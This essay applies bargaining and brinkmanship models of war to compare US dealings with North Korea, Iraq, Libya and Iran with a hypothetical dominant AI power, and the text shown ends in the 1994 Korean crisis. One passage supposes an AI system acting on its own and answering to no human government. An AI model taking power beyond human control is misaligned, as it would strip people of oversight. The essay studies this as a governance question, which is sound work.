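# The United States and nuclear-seeking "rogue states", 1991–2015, as a precedent for a dominant AI power

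## What is being compared with what?

Between the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 and the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2015, the United States tried to stop North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which officials call weapons of mass destruction (WMD). All four states were hostile to the United States and much weaker than it. North Korea built a bomb anyway. American troops invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. The United States left the agreement with Iran in 2018, under a new president.

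A similar problem could arise with artificial intelligence. If one AI system, or a state or company controlling it, became far stronger than every rival, weaker actors might still be able to do it terrible harm. The dominant power could buy them off, pressure them, disarm them by force or bargain with them, and the United States tried all of these. How useful the American record is as a guide depends on how similar the two situations are, so both need to be described fairly exactly.

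### American power after 1991

Scholars of international relations call a world in which one state is militarily far stronger than any other *unipolar*. Monteiro illustrates the American lead with several figures in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*. When he wrote, eighteen countries operated ocean-going war fleets, and the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen combined. At the end of the nineteenth century, Britain had the strongest navy, and its planners aimed only to match the next two. The F-15 fighter had 107 wins and no losses in one-on-one combat. In 1991 Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army and more than 3,000 Soviet-designed tanks, and American forces drove it out of Kuwait with 148 combat deaths.

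Military spending was just as lopsided. Tully's table of 2014 military budgets lists $609.9 billion for the United States, $9.5 billion for Iraq, $3.3 billion for Libya and $0.83 billion for North Korea, with no figure for Iran. Iraq and Libya had new governments by then, so the comparison is a little unfair. An opinion piece at Common Dreams (2007) cites an earlier comparison that includes Iran, in which projected American spending for 2008 was 29 times the combined spending of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

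Even with superiority on this scale, wars against weak states were expensive. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Military expenditure* reports that Congress voted about $238 billion in extra funds for Afghanistan and Iraq over the fiscal years 2003 to 2005. The whole developing world, including China, spent $214 billion on its armed forces in 2004. The first figure covers three years and the second only one, but the extra funds came on top of the regular Pentagon budget. The pattern has lasted. GZERO Media's *US defense spending vs. the world* reports that the United States spent $921 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly as much as the next fourteen countries combined, and that the White House separately requested $200 billion in 2026 to fight Iran.

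American superiority was also uneven. *Command of the Commons* (Posen, 2003) describes a country that had chosen "primacy", a policy of using and widening its lead. The military basis for this policy was control of the sea, air and space, where American forces could move freely and keep others out. But Posen also expected opponents to keep resisting in "contested zones", roughly the areas close to their own territory where local forces fight on better terms. Monteiro adds a more relevant exception, which is that a country with nuclear weapons might hold out against an American attack. A government that feared such an attack therefore had an obvious reason to want a bomb. Monteiro's wider theory is that unipolarity leads to wars between the superpower and weak states that cannot yet deter it.

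### The "rogue state" label

American officials put the four states in one category, although the states had different ideologies and quarrels. Two of them, Iran and Iraq, had fought each other for most of the 1980s.

*Rebels without a conscience* (Homolar, 2011) traces how the category of "rogue state" grew. In the 1970s Americans used words like "rogue", "pariah" and "outlaw" for governments that brutalised their own people, such as Pol Pot's in Cambodia and Idi Amin's in Uganda. Ronald Reagan tied the idea to terrorism in 1985, when he called Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Nicaragua a confederation of terrorist states. He left out Iraq because the United States was then backing Saddam Hussein against Iran. The pursuit of WMD became one of the criteria only after the Cold War.

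Lake (1994), in *Confronting Backlash States*, made the package into policy. Writing in *Foreign Affairs*, Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya as backlash states. He described them as aggressive, closed to the outside world, and driven by a "siege mentality" to seek WMD and the missiles to carry them. He argued that the United States, as the only superpower, had a particular responsibility to "neutralize, contain and, through selective pressure, perhaps eventually transform" them. For Iran and Iraq he proposed "dual containment", which meant restraining both at once instead of building up one against the other.

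Lake's own phrase was "backlash states", but "rogue states" became the usual term. Homolar cites a count of government documents in which it first appears in January 1994, and the Hoover Institution traces its first official use to a speech in Brussels where Clinton warned of missiles from Iran and Libya. American newspapers used it in two articles in 1992 and 129 in 1996.

American Foreign Relations' *Post–cold War Policy*, an encyclopedia entry, lists four offences for which a country was called a "rogue state": seeking WMD, supporting terrorism, severely abusing its own citizens and stridently criticising the United States. Washington applied the list loosely, as Robert Litwak, a former National Security Council official, complained. The Wilson Center's *"Rogue States" Approach Is Counterproductive, Claims Author of New Book* reports that he asked why Cuba, which was neither developing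 WMD nor supporting terrorism, was called a rogue while Pakistan and Syria, both linked to terrorism, were not. He attributed Cuba's inclusion to domestic politics (the Cuban-American vote) and the omission of Pakistan and Syria to diplomatic convenience. He also argued that the label limited Washington's options, because once officials had branded a government an outlaw, anything short of isolating it looked like weakness, even where a limited deal might have served American interests. The sanctions that Washington imposed alone on Iran, Libya and Cuba also angered its closest allies.

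Other critics suspected the motive behind the doctrine. MERIP's *The Rise and Fall of the Rogue Doctrine* (1998) describes it as a successful rationale for military budgets, since it required forces able to fight two wars the size of the 1991 Gulf War at once. Homolar supplies evidence for this. In April 1992 the Senate voted down a proposal to trim the military spending plan by less than 2 percent, and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, explained that enemies like Saddam Hussein arose unexpectedly. By the end of the decade American military spending was almost back to its annual Cold War average. Homolar allows that the four states may have been a real threat and asks only how they came to be the *main* one.

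Her sharpest point is that what officials said about rogue governments did not fit the actual policy. To argue for missile defence, officials said that these governments were irrational and that threats would not stop them. But the policy rested on containment and deterrence (the use of threats to stop someone from acting), which assume an opponent who responds to threats. Anyone borrowing lessons from these cases should check descriptions of future opponents for the same mismatch.

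The U.S. government dropped the term "rogue state" for a while. In the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000) of 19 June, the spokesman, Richard Boucher, said the countries were now "states of concern" because the old category had "outlived its usefulness". He declined to say how many there were. An unnamed official quoted by the Acronym Institute said more frankly that it did not help to call the North Koreans rogues one minute and try to get them to be reasonable the next. Bowen (2000), in *Rogue States*, called the change welcome and overdue. The change did not last, and in January 2002 George W. Bush named Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil". "Rogue state" remains the usual shorthand, and it is best read as a record of which states Washington feared.

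### The treaty, the inspectors and the two routes to a bomb

All four states had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, keep their weapons, but they promise to work towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they broke no such promise by building bombs. A member may leave on three months' notice.

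The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether members keep their commitments. Governments declare their nuclear material and where they hold it. Inspectors then count it, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. If their findings do not match the declaration, the agency's board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The system is good at detecting when declared material goes missing. It is much less able to detect undeclared sites, and inspectors cannot force their way in. North Korea agreed to inspections in 1992 and began blocking them in January 1993. That March, as Homolar recounts, it responded to the pressure by announcing that it would leave the treaty.

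The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, the explosive whose atoms split and cause neighbouring atoms to split in a chain reaction. There are two ways to get it.

The plutonium route starts with a reactor, where some of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium as the reactor runs. Technicians take out the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb. A reactor is a large building that gives off heat, and reprocessing releases telltale gases, so outsiders have a fair chance of noticing.

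The uranium route needs no reactor. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the light variety that a bomb requires. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and feed it through rows of fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 slightly. Most power stations run on fuel at 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent. The same machines can produce both, and most of the work goes into the early stages, so a country with a large stock of power-station fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. A centrifuge hall also uses little electricity and fits inside a mountain.

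Chemical and biological weapons require neither route. Much of the equipment for them also has uses in making pesticides and vaccines, which makes them harder still to track. The four states stood as follows:

- North Korea had a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, later added centrifuges, and tested its first bomb in 2006.
- Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s and worked on biological and nuclear ones before the 1991 war, but had no usable stockpile by the invasion of 2003.
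- Libya made chemical weapons and bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design on the black market, without coming close to a working bomb.
- Iran built centrifuge plants that could serve either power stations or weapons, and had no bomb when it made the agreement of 2015.

### The AI side of the comparison

A *dominant AI power* is an AI system, or a state, company or coalition controlling one, that is far stronger than every rival. The definition covers quite different actors. A government with the best AI would still answer to voters or generals, and a company would answer to its owners and its home country. An AI system acting on its own might answer to none of these, and every human government would then be among the weaker actors.

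The weaker actors matter only if they have *catastrophic leverage*, meaning that they could inflict unacceptable harm but could not win a war. The clearest example is a nuclear-armed state that has fallen behind in AI. Other examples might be a rival laboratory with a slightly older model, or a small group able to make a dangerous pathogen.

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) considers whether a world with one dominant power would be safer than a world of several. The Center studies how conflict involving advanced AI could go badly. The agenda covers states, AI laboratories and other non-state actors in a period when AI changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton writes that a single dominant actor seems preferable at first sight, because the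 more likely one is, the lower the chance of conflict, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". But international-relations scholars have long disagreed about which distribution of power is safest, so the analysis is probably not so simple, and Clifton leaves it as a question for research.

The three works that Clifton cites for this doubt date from 1964 and 1990, before there was a single superpower to study. The record since 1991 bears directly on the part that Clifton's first thought treats as safe. The United States became dominant without fighting its main rival. Its dominance may well have prevented a war between great powers, but it then went to war with Iraq twice, with Serbia, with the Taliban government of Afghanistan and with Gaddafi's Libya, all of them far weaker.

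### When does a lesson transfer?

Lake's policy also relied on a historical precedent. He took the word "containment" from George Kennan, the diplomat who had proposed it in 1947 for the Soviet Union, and applied it to countries with a small fraction of Soviet power. Homolar objects that the familiar word hid the differences between the two situations and steered officials towards familiar answers. An argument from rogue states to AI can go wrong in the same way.

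A lesson from the nuclear record applies to AI only if what caused the historical outcome is also present there. For example, inspectors can catch a country making plutonium because reactors are big and hot and reprocessing leaves traces. A large data centre is also conspicuous, because it uses an enormous amount of electricity, but a copied AI model on a hard drive or a vial of virus is not. Inspection might therefore help a dominant AI power police its rivals' data centres but fail against copied models or viruses. The difference between an AI company and a country is a reason to reject a lesson only if being a country helped produce the historical result.

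Five features of the American cases are plausible causes of what happened, and each needs checking.

| Feature | The United States and the four states | What to ask about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the power gap | Enormous, but not enough to block every blow against allies or troops | Could the dominant power make itself safe from attack, or only win the war afterwards? |
| Number of weaker actors | Four governments with fixed territory | A few states, or also many small groups and AI systems? |
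| Visibility of weapons | Reactors easy to see, centrifuges hard, germs and chemicals harder | Do the dangerous things leave traces? |
| Credibility of promises | A new president could drop what the last one had agreed | Could an AI power bind its own future conduct, and prove it? |
| Cost of force | Cheap at first in Iraq and costly later; in Korea, potentially ruinous from the first day | Would disarming a rival be quick and clean? |

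A small model that Clifton adapts from the political scientist Robert Powell separates the power gap from the cost of force, which are easy to confuse. Two sides dispute something worth *d*. One of them would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting costs each side *c*, so war is worth *pd* − *c* to that side. More power raises *p* towards 1 but leaves *d* and *c* unchanged. If *d* is 100, *p* is 0.95 and *c* is 5, war is worth 90 to the stronger side. If the opponent can destroy a city and *c* is 200, war is worth −105, even though the stronger side still has a 95% chance of winning.

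Visibility and credibility probably deserve the most attention. Clifton follows another political scientist, James Fearon, in asking why rational opponents ever fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war, and finds two answers most plausible. The first is that each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to lie about them. The second is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. (Clifton plays down a third answer, that some prizes cannot be divided, since the two sides could always draw lots weighted by their chances of winning.) A hidden centrifuge hall is an example of the first problem, and a promise that the next president can tear up is an example of the second. Clifton also expects advanced AI to change how well actors can judge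 one another's strength and intentions, and how firmly they can commit to agreements. If so, the American record is least reliable as a guide to visibility and credibility, where it would be most useful.

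## How can a weak state have leverage over a superpower?

None of the four governments could have beaten the United States in a war. Their leverage came from the losses the United States would suffer in defeating them. A superpower that expects such losses to be ruinous has a reason to concede something instead of fighting. A fuller version of the model that Clifton borrows shows how much it should concede and why the two sides might still fight.

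### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that one side's expectation of gain is not enough to explain a war, because a settlement would have spared both sides the losses. He models which settlements both sides would prefer to fighting.

In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 if they agree on the shares, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 less the $20 cost), so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both than fighting. More generally, if side A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B as fractions of the stake, both prefer any peaceful settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

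In the earlier unequal contest over a stake of 100, the strong side wins with probability 0.95 and war costs it 5. War is therefore worth 90 to the strong side (95 − 5), and it will fight rather than concede more than 10. If war costs the weak side 20, fighting is worth −15 to it (5 − 20), so it would rather get none of the stake than fight. Any peaceful bargain therefore gives the weak side between 0 and 10.

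Suppose the weak side then acquires WMD that raise the strong side's losses from war from 5 to 60 and change nothing else. The strong side still wins 95 percent of the time, but war is now worth only 35 to it, so it will concede up to 65. The weak side would fare as badly in a war as before, so it would still accept nothing rather than fight. The range of possible bargains has grown from 0–10 to 0–65, but these numbers don't determine where in that range the two sides will settle.

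A weak state's leverage depends on how the two sides bargain, not just on its arsenal. If the strong side can make a final offer and walk away, it can offer nothing, and the weak side will accept whether or not it has the weapon. If the weak side can seize something worth 65 and leave the strong side to choose between war and acceptance, the strong side will accept. Fearon analyses a bargain of this second kind, in which the side that moves first pushes the other to the limit of what it will tolerate.

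Fearon's model makes three assumptions that he considers mild: there is one true probability of victory, leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries, and the two sides can divide the stake. He measures the cost of war relative to the prize, so a government that cares little about a dispute has a high cost of war even if it would lose few soldiers. A superpower has interests all over the world and cannot care deeply about all of them, so a determined weak state may have some leverage even before it owns any special weapon.

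### Why the two sides might still fight

The weak side knows whether its weapon works, but the strong side has to guess. If the strong side thinks there is a one-half chance that the weapon works, its expected cost of war is 32.5, halfway between 5 for a dud and 60 for a working weapon, and it will concede up to 37.5. A weak side with a dud can therefore gain by bluffing, since it can demand 37 and get it. A weak side with a working weapon may overestimate how seriously its opponent takes the threat and demand 50, which leads to war even though both sides would have preferred any deal between 0 and 65 to fighting.

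Saying truthfully that it has a working weapon does not help a weak state much, because a state with a dud would say the same. Proving it can also be dangerous, since an enemy who has seen the weapon may know where to bomb. Fearon finds a similar problem in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, and most historians think it was willing to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops, and revealing how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

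A government can make its claims more believable by taking steps that a bluffer would find too burdensome or risky, such as mobilising troops or staking its reputation in public. A rational government may therefore choose to run a real risk of war to show that it is serious. It may even fight a war it expects to lose. Fearon mentions Finland's war against the Soviet Union and the Chechens' against Russia as possible attempts to earn a reputation for being hard to subjugate.

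Commitment problems can arise even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the strong side offers the weak side 40 to give up a working weapon. Both prefer this to war. But once the weapon is gone, the strong side's cost of war falls back to 5, and it no longer has reason to let the weak side keep more than 10. The weak side can foresee this and may keep the weapon. Paying in advance shifts the commitment problem to the weak side, which could take the 40 and keep the weapon.

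A state that is still building its weapon can promise never to exploit its future leverage, but nobody can hold it to that promise. The strong side can fight today, when war is worth 90 to it, or wait until it may have to concede 65. In such preventive wars, Fearon argues, the attacker is more afraid of the peace it will have to accept later than of being attacked. He applies this to the war for Kuwait in 1991. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a hard bargain.

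Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can try to compensate its rival now for the advantage it will have later, but it can concede at most everything now in dispute. If the coming shift is larger than that, no concession is enough. A nuclear programme can produce a shift of this size. In the example, the most the strong side will concede jumps from 10 to 65, and the jump could come in the week of a successful test.

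Powell also thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In the usual models, a government that knows everything about its opponent always prefers to make whatever concessions will prevent a war, because war is destructive. But British leaders in 1939 became more willing to fight Hitler as they became surer of what he wanted. Private information also has trouble explaining long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually knew a good deal about each other's strength. American disputes with North Korea and Iran have lasted decades, so ignorance was probably not the only obstacle there either, although the United States could still have been unsure what was hidden in their tunnels.

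Keeping the peace can also be expensive. If the strong side spends 3 units a year containing the weak side, it will have spent 60 after twenty years. A war that cost 40 and permanently removed the threat could look cheaper, even to a government with perfect information. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war.

### The power to hurt

The weapon in the example did not change the odds of victory, but it increased what the strong side would concede. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose writing on bargaining shaped American nuclear strategy, explained why in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An army can take what it wants by force, or it can threaten harm to get concessions. For most of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's cities, so the side that could win was usually also the side that could threaten harm. With nuclear missiles, a country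 that is sure to lose a war may still be able to destroy a city, and it can bargain with that ability.

A small arsenal can create a great deal of this power. Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) cites a calculation that one 20-kiloton bomb, dropped on a sparsely populated city without civil defence, would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000. It also quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote in 1969 that a decision that led to even one bomb on one city would be a "catastrophic blunder". Americans would probably consider few regional disputes worth the loss of a city.

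But a weak state that used such a weapon against the United States would expect American retaliation to destroy it, so its threat to use one is not very believable. Why would a superpower pay any attention to that threat?

### Brinkmanship

Schelling's answer was "threats that leave something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely. He can move missiles out of storage, give local officers more authority, or let a border clash continue. Each step adds to the danger that someone will panic, misread a radar screen or disobey an order. Both sides face this danger, and each must keep deciding whether to give in or hold out a little longer. Strategists call this brinkmanship. It does not require anyone to be reckless, because leaders may hate every step and still prefer it to backing down.

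Powell defines a state's *resolve* as the largest risk of disaster it would run in order to prevail. Let *w* be the value of prevailing, *s* the loss from giving in and *d* the loss from disaster. If a state runs a risk *r* and prevails unless disaster occurs, its expected value is *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. If it gives in, it gets −*s*. The two are equal when *r* is (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*), which is the state's resolve. Resolve therefore rises with the stakes and falls as the disaster gets worse.

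Suppose that giving in to the weak side's demand would leave the strong side worse off by 2, and a disaster would leave it worse off by 60. By refusing, the strong side only keeps what it already has, so *w* is zero and its resolve is 2/60, or 3.3 percent. It should give in if the risk of disaster is higher than that. Suppose also that a disaster would leave the weak side worse off by 100, and that it would lose nothing by dropping the demand. The weak side should run a 3.3 percent risk only if getting what it demands is worth more than about 3.4 to it. It can still win the contest if it cares enough about the demand, even though a disaster would hurt it more than the strong side.

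The same calculation for larger demands shows how quickly this gets harder.

| Cost of the demand to the strong side | Highest risk the strong side would run to refuse it | What the demand must be worth to the weak side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 16.7% | 20 |
| 30 | 50% | 100 |

With these numbers, the weak side never wins a contest when both sides care equally about the outcome. To win, it has to care roughly 1.7 times as much as the strong side when the demand is tiny, and more than three times as much when the demand is large. A small nuclear state would therefore find it easier to extort minor favours than major ones.

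A weak state is in its strongest position when it is defending its own government. If overthrowing the regime is worth 5 to the strong state, the strong state's resolve is 5/65, or 7.7 percent. If the regime would lose 90 by falling from power and 100 in a disaster, its resolve is 90 percent. Powell's most important conclusion about rogue states is that when a regime's survival is at issue, the balance of resolve will usually favour the regime so clearly that the United States will leave it alone. This holds whether or not the regime is unusually aggressive.

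Powell defines "rogue" more precisely than officials did, as a state with high resolve, which will accept more risk than an ordinary state before it backs down. He sees little evidence that any leader would rather suffer American nuclear retaliation than back down. In his model, the more resolute the United States believes its opponent to be, the less likely it is to intervene. This gives a weak state a reason to appear tougher than it is, so private information matters here too.

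If both sides know who has more resolve, there is no crisis, because the side that would eventually give in does so at the start. Crises happen when each side thinks it might have more resolve. Powell compares them to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The highest bidder wins, but both sides run the risk that the loser bid, because the danger keeps growing until one of them quits. It therefore makes sense for a state to quit well before it reaches the limit of its resolve. In one of Powell's illustrations, a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. He also finds that opponents with moderate resolve are the most dangerous. The United States can push aside an opponent with very little resolve and will avoid a very determined one, but it is most likely to stumble into disaster with one whose resolve it cannot judge.

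Missile defence can reduce a weak state's leverage, but in Powell's model a partly effective defence can also make a crisis more likely. President Bush ordered the deployment of a national system in December 2002. His defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had argued that without one, rogue states could use "nuclear blackmail" to stop the United States from resisting aggression. In the model, a defence raises American resolve by reducing the damage from a disaster. Suppose giving in to a demand would be a loss of 2 for the strong side and a gain of 10 for the weak side, whose resolve is then 10/110, or 9.1 percent. Without defences, the strong side's resolve is 3.3 percent, and it clearly ought to give in. If a defence halves the expected damage, its resolve rises to 6.7 percent. That is close enough to the weak side's resolve for each to hope that the other will quit first, so a crisis becomes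 more likely. If the defence removes 90 percent of the damage, the strong side's resolve is 33 percent and the weak side should back down.

This is why Powell expects a mediocre defence to increase the chance of a nuclear strike on the United States, even if nobody overestimates how well it works. Americans would get their way more often, but they would do so by pushing harder in crises. In his simulations, the defence has to be almost flawless before the chance of an attack falls below where it started. The planned system was reportedly meant to be 95 percent effective against a small attack, but William Perry, a former defense secretary, thought it might manage 80 to 90 percent on a test range and much less in practice. Powell warns that his simulations are only "suggestive", since he had to guess at the costs and at what each side believes about the other, so the direction of the effect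 is more trustworthy than its size.

The theory also requires that crises can get out of control, though the risk need not be large. Scholars disagree about whether new nuclear states are more prone to accidents than the old ones were, but even those who expect fewer accidents concede that there is some risk.

### If Iraq had had the bomb in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, before it had a nuclear weapon. In *U.S. Security Policy in a Nuclear-Armed World*, Posen (2000, first published 1997) asked what would have been different if Iraq had already had a few nuclear weapons that it could deliver within its own region. It could not have struck the United States, but it could have threatened the Saudi ports and airfields through which American troops had to arrive.

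The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* discusses the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that the spread of nuclear weapons is not necessarily something to avoid, because they make their owners very cautious with one another. On this reasoning, if Iraq had had nuclear weapons when it took Kuwait, other powers would have considered it too dangerous to use force against Iraq.

Brinkmanship theory gives a less tidy answer, because the result depends on which of two possible aims the United States had. The first was to get Iraq out of Kuwait. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the United States would have counted leaving Kuwait to Iraq as a loss of 20 and a nuclear attack on its forces as a loss of 60. Its resolve is then 20/60, or 33 percent. Suppose also that Saddam Hussein would have gained 30 by keeping Kuwait, lost 10 in a humiliating retreat and lost 100 from American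 retaliation. His resolve is then 40/130, or 31 percent. Powell expects the most dangerous crises when the two sides are nearly even, as they are here. The second possible aim was to march on Baghdad and remove Saddam. This would have been the contest over regime survival described above, in which the regime's resolve was 90 percent and the superpower's was less than 8 percent.

So a bomb might well have protected Saddam's rule without making it safe for him to keep Kuwait. The coalition that freed Kuwait in 1991 stopped short of Baghdad even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed Iraq, it would probably have had to promise in advance to stop there, and Saddam would have had to believe the promise.

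The 1990 crisis is a reason for caution about such calculations. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, a study of the confrontation, Saddam and his lieutenants expected the United States to oppose the invasion and respond in some way. Captured documents show that they took the American nuclear arsenal very seriously. They invaded anyway and then refused to leave, although they had no bomb of their own. A nuclear-armed Iraq might have been bolder still, but Saddam did not need nuclear weapons to defy a superpower. The timing of the invasion is even more puzzling because his nuclear programme was advancing rapidly and he would not have had to wait long for a bomb.

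In *We Can Live With a Nuclear Iran*, Posen (2006) accepted that a nuclear-armed Iran might try to blackmail nearby states without nuclear weapons into raising oil prices, cutting production or refusing to work with the United States. But many of those states are American allies, so Iran's threats would involve a superpower with a far larger arsenal. He also thought Iran was unlikely to give a bomb to terrorists, because the victim might trace the weapon and take terrible revenge on Iran.

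### Does a single superpower make these fights more likely?

The models so far describe any strong state facing any weak one. In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro (2011) examines what changes when there is only one superpower. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with Washington could often turn to Moscow for weapons and protection. After 1991 it had no rival superpower to turn to, a situation Monteiro calls "extreme self-help". In the bargaining model, a state without a sponsor has to develop its own ability to raise the cost of war.

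The rest of Monteiro's argument follows from the two causes of war described above. A minor power that refuses to accommodate the United States has a strong incentive to build weapons secretly, including nuclear ones if possible. Washington cannot see exactly what is being built and cannot trust promises to stop, so it may strike first. The minor power keeps building because it cannot trust American promises not to strike. Conflict can also arise because minor powers do not know how far they can change existing arrangements before the superpower objects. Monteiro uses the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 war over Kosovo to illustrate what happens when a superpower defends existing arrangements, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate what happens when it tries to change them. His cases of nuclear proliferation are North Korea and Iran.

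By his count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. A superpower could avoid these wars by withdrawing from the world, but he expects other states would then fight one another more, perhaps including the major powers. He recommends that the United States defend the military status quo and let other countries grow richer, and accepts this would still mean frequent wars with minor powers. He admits that two decades are too few to test the theory properly.

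Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, admired Monteiro's argument but objected to its conclusion. Monteiro had counted the share of years that great powers spend at war, in a period with only one great power. Wohlforth called this a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He noted that on nearly every other measure, including the number of wars, the number of people killed and the chance that any given state is at war, the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century. He also noted that well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from the long campaigns against insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. A theory about how governments respond to a superpower does not obviously explain those campaigns.

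Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because Wohlforth's figures measure how safe the world was and Monteiro's measure how often the dominant state fought. Wohlforth's are more relevant to judging whether a superpower is good for humanity. Monteiro's are more relevant to predicting its relations with weak and hostile states, although they count a year of war in Kosovo the same as a year of war in Iraq.

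In a debate on the book that Monteiro developed from the article (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues 2015, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*), Michael Beckley challenged the mechanism itself, arguing that no country had begun a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. All the states in Monteiro's account, including North Korea and Iran, began theirs while the Soviet Union still existed, and proliferation researchers find that governments mostly want nuclear weapons because of local enemies. Syria may be an exception to Beckley's claim, since Israel bombed a building there in 2007 that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Even so, Monteiro's theory would lead us to expect a rush for weapons, and Syria is only one possible case in more than two decades.

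Beckley also doubted that a lone superpower is especially tempted to attack. In the Cold War, a minor government anywhere might tip the balance between Washington and Moscow, so both intervened all over the world. Without a rival, the superpower can attack more easily but has less to gain. This fits Powell's analysis, in which resolve depends on the stakes as well as the damage. Beckley's argument does not explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, unless American leaders thought the stakes were much higher than Beckley supposes.

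On balance, Beckley seems right that the commitment problem arises between any two unequal enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union both clashed with minor powers throughout the Cold War, and a weak state with a powerful enemy has a reason to want a bomb however many other superpowers there are. When there is only one superpower, though, the weak state is less likely to find a protector. Wohlforth doubts that this matters as much as Monteiro thinks, because reliable protectors were always hard to find. Beckley notes that most states with a protector during the Cold War still built or considered nuclear weapons, for fear that their protector would abandon them.

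## Why did Washington pay North Korea to freeze its reactors?

By 1992, North Korea could no longer rely on its Cold War protectors, the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union opened relations with South Korea in 1990 and soon demanded hard currency for oil that it used to sell to the North cheaply. China recognised South Korea in 1992. The North Korean government was poor and isolated, but it had a reactor at Yongbyon that had been making plutonium since 1986.

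The nuclear programme was much older than this isolation. *Going Critical* is a history by Joel Wit, Daniel Poneman and Robert Gallucci, three American officials who worked on the crisis. A chapter posted online by Brookings (2016) begins in 1956, when Moscow and Pyongyang signed two agreements and North Korean scientists began training at a Soviet nuclear centre. In 1959 the two governments agreed to set up a research centre near Yongbyon. Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, was showing interest in nuclear weapons by the early 1960s, when he still had both protectors. After 1990 he needed fuel, and Yongbyon was something the United States might pay him to shut down.

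### The missing plutonium

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and that the amount was about 90 grams. Plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, so chemists can work out when a sample was separated. The inspectors' samples pointed to at least three rounds of reprocessing, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American intelligence thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

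The inspectors asked to visit two sites that looked like nuclear waste stores. The visits might have settled the question, but North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, after American diplomats agreed to a joint statement with assurances against the threat or use of force.

The situation became more dangerous in May 1994, when technicians at Yongbyon began unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor. The rods held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs. They were also the best remaining evidence of how much fuel the operators had removed earlier, which inspectors could have calculated if they knew where each rod had sat. The operators destroyed that evidence by mixing up the rods.

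President Clinton's government began seeking United Nations sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. The Pentagon also prepared a plan to bomb Yongbyon. William Perry, then defense secretary, later wrote that he had been confident an air strike could destroy the reactor without spreading radioactivity, but he worried about how North Korea would respond.

### The guns near Seoul

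Seoul, which had more than ten million people in 1994, lies about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korea's largest guns and rocket launchers. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Military Options in Korea's End Game*, whenever Washington seemed to be considering force, Pyongyang threatened drastic action and used its conventional forces to make an invasion of the South believable. American generals made this threat more believable. In December 1993 the Air Force chief, Merrill McPeak, told a newspaper that he couldn't say whether American forces would stop the North Koreans before they reached Seoul, and two days later the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said much the same.

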